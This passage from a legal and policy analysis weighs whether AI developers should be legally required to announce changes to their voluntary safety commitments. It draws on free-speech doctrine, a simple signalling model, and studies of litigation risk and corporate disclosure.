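Developers would also argue that their safety statements contribute to a public debate, and that the First Amendment protects such speech more strongly than advertising. The government can generally punish misleading commercial speech without proving much fault. It has far less power to punish mistakes in political argument, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak.

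The leading dispute over this boundary began in the 1990s, when activists and journalists accused Nike's contractors in Asia of mistreating factory workers. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and to university presidents and athletic directors, whose institutions bought its products. It said that the workers received the wages local law required and that its rules protected them from abuse. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, alleged that such statements were false and sued under California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. He did not claim to have relied on the statements or lost anything himself.

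Two lower courts regarded Nike's statements as part of a public debate and sided with the company. In 2002 California's Supreme Court reversed them, four to three. It looked at the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike was a business, its audience included customers and people likely to influence customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The court concluded that the statements were commercial speech, even though working conditions abroad were a matter of public concern. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked liability for an honest error in its reply.

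The US Supreme Court took the case, *Nike v. Kasky*, but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented from the dismissal, partly because he worried that a law letting any Californian sue might discourage companies from speaking about public issues. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, most of it for programmes to improve working conditions. The California decision still binds courts in that state, but not elsewhere. Proposition 64 has since removed much of Breyer's worry, because a plaintiff in Kasky's position could no longer sue.

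Under California's test, a page that tells hospitals how a developer checks its models is probably commercial speech, while a chief executive's essay urging governments to slow down AI probably isn't. A safety framework is harder to classify. It describes the company's own operations, as Nike's letters did, but the developer writes it largely for officials, researchers and critics. The case for treating it as commercial is stronger if the sales team sends it to customers.

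The free speech argument would also be weaker against a claim over a failure to update than it was against Kasky's claim. A company in a heated debate can easily make an honest mistake about conditions in a distant factory, but a developer's executives know when they have cut their own safety budget. Requiring them to disclose the cut would not punish them for their side of the debate, although, as with SB 53, the free speech objection would be more serious if they also had to justify the cut.

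### Rivals, and the commitments nobody can enforce

A competitor may be better able to sue than any customer. The Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a business sue a rival whose misleading promotion has cost it sales or damaged its reputation. A developer that had kept an expensive testing programme could sue a rival that had ended its own but still advertised it. The developer would have the money and expertise to sue, and a court could order the rival to stop making the claim. But the Act would apply only if the rival made the claim in commercial promotion. A developer might also hesitate to expose its own record to the same scrutiny, and Elon Musk's case against OpenAI showed how easily a company can portray a competitor's lawsuit as an attempt to hold it back.

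The table estimates who could act if a publicly traded American developer dropped a commitment without notice and did not mention it again. Some entries instead assume that an old page or advertisement remained in use. "Possible" means that the enforcer would need some further fact, such as a fall in the share price or a customer who had relied on the commitment. The last column includes rivals. Promises to publish research and pledges made only to governments have no likely enforcer. The new White House accord counts as a pledge made only to governments unless a signatory uses it to attract customers or investors. A promise to pause is only slightly better protected, because Anthropic describes the policy that used to contain it as a "voluntary framework" and developers may succeed in keeping such documents outside SB 53.

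| Commitment | Investors | SEC | FTC and state consumer law | California under SB 53 | Customers, groups and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features in current advertising | Possible | Possible | Likely | Only for catastrophic risks | Possible |
| Notice before a change to a privacy policy | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | No | Possible |
| Outside testing, in a framework published under SB 53 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible |
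| Promise to pause, in a separate voluntary policy | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Disputed | Unlikely |
| Share of computing power for safety research | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if used to win customers | Only if in the framework | Possible |
| Release of future models' weights | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if used to win customers | Only if in the framework | Possible |
| Control by an independent trust | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
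| Publication of research | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Pledge made only to a government | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if in the framework | Unlikely |

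## Whether the duty would make developers promise less

Opponents of a duty to update expect it to make developers promise less, because investors, regulators and customers cannot enforce a pledge that was never made. If a developer must announce every change of plan, they argue, its safest course is to promise nothing, or something so vague that no later decision could contradict it. Supporters reply that the duty would mostly deter developers that were likely to drop their pledges anyway, so people could trust the remaining pledges more.

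### How a pledge could disappear

Suppose a duty to update had been in force in January and the executives in the computing example had shown their announcement to a lawyer. She would have worried about "15 percent for three years", because somebody would have to measure the share every quarter, report any shortfall to her and decide whether it called for a notice. "We will continue to invest heavily in safety research" would have required none of this work, and the executives could have repeated it truthfully after the September cut. The researcher, the hospital and the ministry would have had no false belief to correct, but they would have learned almost nothing about the company's plans.

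Brill saw a conflict between two ways of protecting investors. Congress created the 1995 safe harbour to encourage forward-looking statements, but a duty to update makes them more burdensome. He thought courts would prefer having more forecasts to having forecasts that are kept up to date.

The loss could be more serious for AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and calls developers' voluntary commitments "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". That understates the new statutes in California and Europe, but many commitments still aren't backed by law. A pledge can also affect what a developer does. If a product team asks for the safety researchers' machines, the researchers can cite a published figure of 15 percent more effectively than a promise to "invest heavily".

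But developers have other reasons to be vague. Anthropic hedged the goals in its roadmap and xAI softened its framework, although neither had a general duty to update. Opponents of the duty therefore need to show that it would make developers noticeably vaguer than they already are.

### What a costlier pledge could tell people

Supporters think a duty to update would screen developers much as a guarantee screens used-car dealers. Only a dealer who knows that an engine is sound can offer a twelve-month guarantee cheaply, so buyers learn something from the offer. They would learn nothing if dealers could ignore claims without anyone finding out, because then every dealer would offer the guarantee.

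A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a pledge brings a developer 10 units of benefit in recruits, customers and goodwill from governments, and the developer loses 20 if the public learns it has changed course. The public finds out about a silent change one time in four. Alder, a cautious developer, has a 30 percent chance of changing course, and Birch, which is under more pressure, has a 60 percent chance.

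Without a duty, Alder and Birch would both keep quiet about a change. Alder's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.25 × 20, or 1.5, so it nets 8.5 from pledging. Birch expects to lose 3 and nets 7, so both make the pledge. Even a developer certain to change course would net 5, so people cannot tell from the pledge which developers will keep it.

Suppose developers must announce every change to their pledges. Pledging gains a developer 10, and announcing a change loses it 20. Alder has a 30 percent chance of changing course, so it expects to lose 6 and come out 4 ahead. Birch has a 60 percent chance, so it expects to lose 12 and end up 2 behind. Only Alder pledges. With these numbers, a developer will pledge if its chance of changing course is below 50 percent.

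Now suppose that the duty also attracts unfounded lawsuits, which cost each developer that pledges an expected 5, even if it keeps its word. Alder would now expect to lose 1 by pledging, so it stops pledging too. The cut-off falls to 25 percent. The table also shows the average results for ten developers like Alder and ten like Birch.

| Rule | Alder nets | Birch nets | Pledges made | Pledges kept | Changes that stay hidden |
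|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 8.5 | 7 | 20 | 11 | 6.75 |
| Duty to update | 4 | −2 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Duty plus unfounded suits | −1 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sides can use these figures. With the duty, the chance that a developer keeps any given pledge rises from 55 percent to 70 percent, and nobody goes on believing a pledge that has been abandoned. But the number of pledges that developers make and keep falls from eleven to seven. The public loses only information if the developers behind the four lost pledges do the same safety work anyway, but it also loses the work if they would have done it only because of a pledge.

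The model assumes that developers know how likely they are to change course, that they all obey the duty, and that an announced change harms a developer as much as an exposed one. It also treats the likelihood of changing course as fixed, although a developer that must announce a change might decide to keep a pledge it would otherwise have dropped.

The least realistic assumption is probably that a pledge earns 10 under any rules. People should value pledges more when only reliable developers make them. If the chance that a developer will keep its pledge rises from 55 to 70 percent, and the pledge's value rises in proportion, a pledge earns about 12.7. Alder then nets 1.7 despite the unfounded suits, so it pledges again, while Birch would still lose 4.3 by pledging. Without the suits, Birch would net 0.7 and might start pledging, which would lower the value of a pledge again. Small differences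 in numbers that nobody has measured can therefore determine whether the duty deters only unreliable developers from pledging or reliable ones too.

### Companies' forecasts and the risk of lawsuits

The closest evidence concerns companies' forecasts of their own earnings, which are also voluntary and can also lead to lawsuits. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after Congress created the safe harbour. Afterwards, more of the companies issued forecasts and the average number of forecasts rose, both by statistically significant amounts. The change was greater among companies at higher risk of a lawsuit, which suggests fear of lawsuits had been holding them back. The forecasts were about as accurate as before.

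Stanford Business School (1998) described an earlier version of the research, which covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Some companies, especially in computers and software, had begun to give more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. But technology companies were also booming in the mid-1990s, and comparing two years cannot fully separate the effect of the boom from that of the law. In 1997 SEC staff had reported that companies seemed reluctant to disclose much more than before. Both findings could be right if the safe harbour mattered mainly in industries where investors often sued.

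Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, used a stronger research design. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws that require shareholders to ask a company's board to act before they sue its managers on the company's behalf. Boards usually refuse, because the directors are often among the people shareholders want to sue. By one estimate, the laws reduced such suits by a third. The researchers compared companies incorporated in those states with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after each law. Since the states acted in different years, a nationwide boom is unlikely to explain the results.

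| Type of disclosure | Company-years in the sample | Change after the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecasts | 30,873 | 12.13 percent more frequent |
| Management's discussion in the annual report | 19,413 | 6.67 percent longer |
| Voluntary reports of events | 39,055 | 7.76 percent more frequent |

The figure for forecasts is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to an increase of about 29 percent in the number of forecasts. It is based on only the last five states to pass such laws, because the forecast data start in 1998. Companies disclosed more good news and more bad news, and their forecasts became more precise. The effect was strongest where lawsuits had been most likely. This is good evidence that legal risk can discourage companies from disclosing information, although the companies were already disclosing some before the laws passed.

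Companies also disclose less after investors sue them. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2008), Rogers and Van Buskirk studied 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 and found that the sued companies became less likely to issue a forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. The forecasts they still issued had shorter horizons, gave wider ranges and were less likely to contain numbers. These forecasts were no less accurate than before, so the companies seem to have chosen to reveal less. In *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), Lowry accepted that the reduction looked robust but questioned what it meant.

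Later evidence suggests that the reduction was mainly in good news. After 654 lawsuits over earnings news filed between 2001 and 2015, the sued companies issued fewer optimistic forecasts and more warnings of bad news than similar companies that had not been sued, and they issued those warnings sooner. Another test points away from the argument that the threat of lawsuits discourages forecasts. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made it harder for investors to sue companies in the western states, and those companies then issued fewer forecasts. The American Accounting Association explains that researchers could compare these companies with others that the ruling did not affect, which let them separate the effect of lawsuits on disclosure from the effect of disclosure on lawsuits.

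Robinson, Skinner and Wang distinguish two fears that help explain the mixed results. Managers will disclose more if they fear a lawsuit for leaving something out, and less if they fear one over a statement that turns out to be wrong. A duty to update would create both fears, giving the executives a reason in January not to mention 15 percent and, if they mentioned it anyway, a reason in September to announce the cut. The studies of forecasts therefore support both the worry that developers would make fewer pledges and the hope that they would issue more notices.

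The evidence gives less support to the idea that legal risk screens out unreliable speakers. If it did, forecasts should have become less accurate once the risk fell, as careless companies began making them too. Johnson and colleagues found no such decline. But accuracy is a poor measure of companies' sincerity, because a sincere forecast can be wrong through bad luck.

Making it harder to sue can have other drawbacks. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, studied the same state laws as Bourveau and colleagues. They found that insiders' trades in their own companies' shares became more profitable and that insiders sold more shares before disappointing earnings. The laws that encouraged managers to talk to investors also seem to have made it easier for insiders to profit at investors' expense.

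### Australia's continuous disclosure

Australia has gone much further than a duty to update. Listed companies must promptly disclose any information that a reasonable person would expect to materially affect their share price, subject to the stock exchange's rules. They can't avoid this duty by making no promises. In return, they can raise large sums without a prospectus, on the theory that the market already knows nearly everything important about them.

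The statutory penalties that Australia first attached to its disclosure rules in the 1990s may not have changed much on their own. Any increase in voluntary disclosure occurred only among smaller companies and those that were doing badly.

Parliament later made private lawsuits easier and then harder again. From 2002 investors could win compensation without showing that a company had been at fault. In May 2020 the government temporarily made companies liable only if they had acted knowingly, recklessly or negligently, because the pandemic had made it hard for them to judge which information would affect their share prices. Parliament made this change permanent in August 2021. Allens (2024), a law firm, notes that the Treasury had by then seen an increase in material announcements. The increase fits the chilling argument, but companies also had much more to announce during a pandemic.

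Kevin Lewis, a former compliance chief at Australia's main stock exchange, reviewed the change for the government. In the Australian Treasury's *Independent review of the changes to the continuous disclosure laws* (2024), he concluded that two years had been too short to judge most of its effects. He expected the change to have little, if any, effect on the number of class actions, but thought it was hampering the regulator. He recommended removing the requirement to prove fault for the regulator but keeping it for private litigants. The government accepted his main recommendations in its *Albanese Government response to the independent review of continuous disclosure regime amendments* (2024).

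Australia's experience shows that an economy can operate under a much broader duty than the one proposed for AI developers. It provides little evidence about whether developers would make fewer pledges, because Australian companies have to disclose important news whether or not they have promised anything.

### Companies that stopped talking about climate goals

Climate targets resemble AI commitments more closely, since companies set them voluntarily, address them partly to the public and may take years to meet them. In a 2022 survey of about 1,200 companies by South Pole, a climate consultancy, nearly a quarter said that they would not publicise their science-based emissions targets. They may have feared accusations of greenwashing or political attacks, but they had kept the targets. If developers reacted to a duty to update in the same way, outsiders would know less, but the safety work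 might continue.

Companies appear to see a relatively high risk of lawsuits in publishing their past emissions and a relatively low risk in publishing emissions targets, according to a LexBlog summary of research on environmental disclosure. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of the duty. However, the risk may seem low because companies are not clearly required to update their targets, and a new duty could make targets seem riskier.

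Companies have also faced few consequences for staying silent about missed targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 had failed and that 320 of the targets had disappeared from view. The failures attracted little press coverage, although the companies had earned better coverage and environmental ratings when they announced the targets. The model's assumption that the public discovers one silent change in four may therefore be too high.

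### How far the evidence applies to AI

The shift towards vagueness seems the finding most likely to carry over to AI developers. A developer can replace "15 percent" with "a substantial share" as easily as a company can stop putting numbers in its forecasts. A lawyer who has defended a lawsuit over a precise pledge will probably recommend the vaguer wording.

The risk to an honest developer should be smaller, though, because a developer has more control over its pledges than a company has over its earnings. It can comply with the duty by either keeping the pledge or publishing a notice. Investors may also have no loss to sue over.

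Averages over thousands of companies are also a weak guide to the handful of developers that train the most capable models. When one company in ten issues fewer forecasts, investors still have plenty of others to read, but if Anthropic stopped publishing Risk Reports, outsiders would lose much of what they know about how a leading developer judges the dangers of its own models.

In a passage of its registration statement that Lansing quotes, Anthropic warned investors that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or for "more stringent requirements applicable to us compared to less transparent competitors", and could continue to do so. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the quoted passage gives no example. It is therefore better evidence that developers have an incentive to be less open than of how strong that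 incentive is. Despite the risk it described, Anthropic has continued to publish a great deal.

If Anthropic is right, a duty that applied only to developers with detailed pledges would make the problem worse. A secretive rival would avoid both the stricter demands and the notices. Legislators can reduce this advantage by requiring a minimum of disclosure from every large developer, as SB 53 does. The duty to update would then make it more burdensome to go beyond the minimum, but every large developer would still have to disclose something.

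### What rivals would do with a notice

A developer's competitors would read its notices too. Suppose two developers, Cedar and Elm, have each promised three months of outside testing before they release a model. Testing delays their releases, so Cedar will keep testing only if it thinks there is at least a 70 percent chance that Elm is still testing too. There is a 40 percent chance that Elm will drop its tests this year, and if it did, Cedar would have a one in four chance of hearing about it without a duty.

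Without a duty, Cedar can be only 67 percent confident that Elm is still testing when it hears nothing, because Elm has quietly stopped in 30 of those 90 cases. Cedar therefore stops as well. With a duty that Elm reliably obeys, Cedar can take silence to mean that Elm is still testing, so it stops only if Elm publishes a notice, which happens 40 percent of the time.

The duty has the opposite effect if Cedar needs only 60 percent confidence. Without the duty, Cedar would stop only when it found out about a silent change, which would happen 10 percent of the time. With the duty, it would stop 40 percent of the time. Notice helps suspicious developers keep their commitments, but it gives trusting ones a reason to drop theirs when rivals do.

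Arms control offers an example of both effects. In December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. During those months it negotiated an agreement with Russia to reduce nuclear warheads, which the two presidents signed in May 2002. But the day after the withdrawal took effect in June, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by another arms treaty, START II.

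Some developers already make their plans depend on what others do, as OpenAI does in its clause about rivals' releases. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing implies that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will carry out the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry takes part. Developers can apply such conditions honestly only if they know what their rivals are doing. A duty to update would give them dated statements instead of rumours, and would make it harder for a developer to justify weaker safeguards by claiming that everyone else had already weakened theirs.

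Notice before a change takes effect would be more useful than notice afterwards. If Elm had to announce the release of an untested model 30 days ahead, Cedar, a customer or a government could try to dissuade it. But Cedar could also use the 30 days to prepare its own untested release. The case for advance notice is therefore strongest when somebody other than a competitor can respond.

### Designs that could limit the chilling

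The most direct remedy for unfounded lawsuits is a safe harbour for prompt notice. A developer that published the old wording, the new wording and the date within, say, ten days of its decision would have a complete defence to any claim that it had failed to update. In the model, if this removed the 5 units of expected legal cost, Alder would pledge again and Birch would still not pledge. Unlike the existing safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which rewards companies for giving warnings before anything has changed, this one would reward them for disclosing the change itself. It should not protect a pledge that the developer never meant to keep, or a notice that is itself a half-truth. It could not protect a developer's reputation either, so the prospect of reputational harm would still deter developers like Birch from pledging.

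Expiry dates would shorten the time a developer has to track a pledge and reduce the chance of an embarrassing notice. If Birch's 60 percent chance of changing course is spread evenly over three years, the chance in any one year is about 26 percent. Its expected loss from a one-year pledge would then be 5.3 units instead of 12, if a change were just as embarrassing. Birch would make the pledge if people valued it more than about half as much as the three-year version.

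Expiry dates alone might not be enough. A researcher who plans to stay at a developer for several years, or a ministry deciding whether to legislate, needs to know what will happen after a pledge expires. A developer could also let an inconvenient pledge expire without comment and leave people to assume it had been renewed. An expiry date therefore works best if the developer briefly says, when the date comes, whether the pledge continues.

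Labels that separate promises from intentions, like those in the British takeover rules, would let a developer publish an exact figure without guaranteeing it. "We intend to give safety research 15 percent" is much more informative than "we will invest heavily". Suppose Birch gains only 4 units from stating an intention but loses only 5 if it announces a change. Birch would net 1 unit and publish its plan, whereas it would make no promise at all. Developers might label everything an intention. Even then, readers would know that no one had promised them anything, and developers would still have to announce changes.

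A public register would make commitments easier to monitor. The duty would apply only to registered commitments, so the developer's lawyers would not have to search years of speeches and interviews for statements to update. The register would keep old versions, so rivals and journalists could look up changes in one place. But a developer might register modest commitments and make much bolder ones on its own website. To prevent this, the law could require a developer that publicises a commitment as binding to register it within a few weeks or state clearly that it is not registered.

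Legislators could also let only a regulator enforce the duty, as California does under SB 53. This would prevent private lawyers from bringing weak cases in the hope of a settlement. Some evidence suggests that a regulator's penalties can affect a whole industry. Chen, Choi and colleagues found in *The effectiveness of sanctions on disclosure regulation* that after a company in Australia received a civil or administrative sanction for a disclosure failure, shares in other companies in its industry became easier to trade relative to shares elsewhere. This may be because those companies began to disclose more reliably, or because investors expected them to.

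The weakness of this design is that it depends entirely on one regulator. If the regulator is short of staff or reluctant to confront a powerful company, developers may conclude that they can ignore the duty. If nobody enforced the duty, both developers in the model would soon return to the first row of the table, where they pledge freely and change course without saying so.

Lewis's approach offers a compromise by requiring the regulator to prove less than private litigants. For AI commitments, legislators could let the regulator seek penalties for a missing notice without proving fault. They could also let anyone who had relied on a pledge ask a court to order the notice, but not to award damages. A watchdog group could then act when the regulator did not. Lawyers would have little reason to bring a weak case, because the most they could win is an order to publish the notice.
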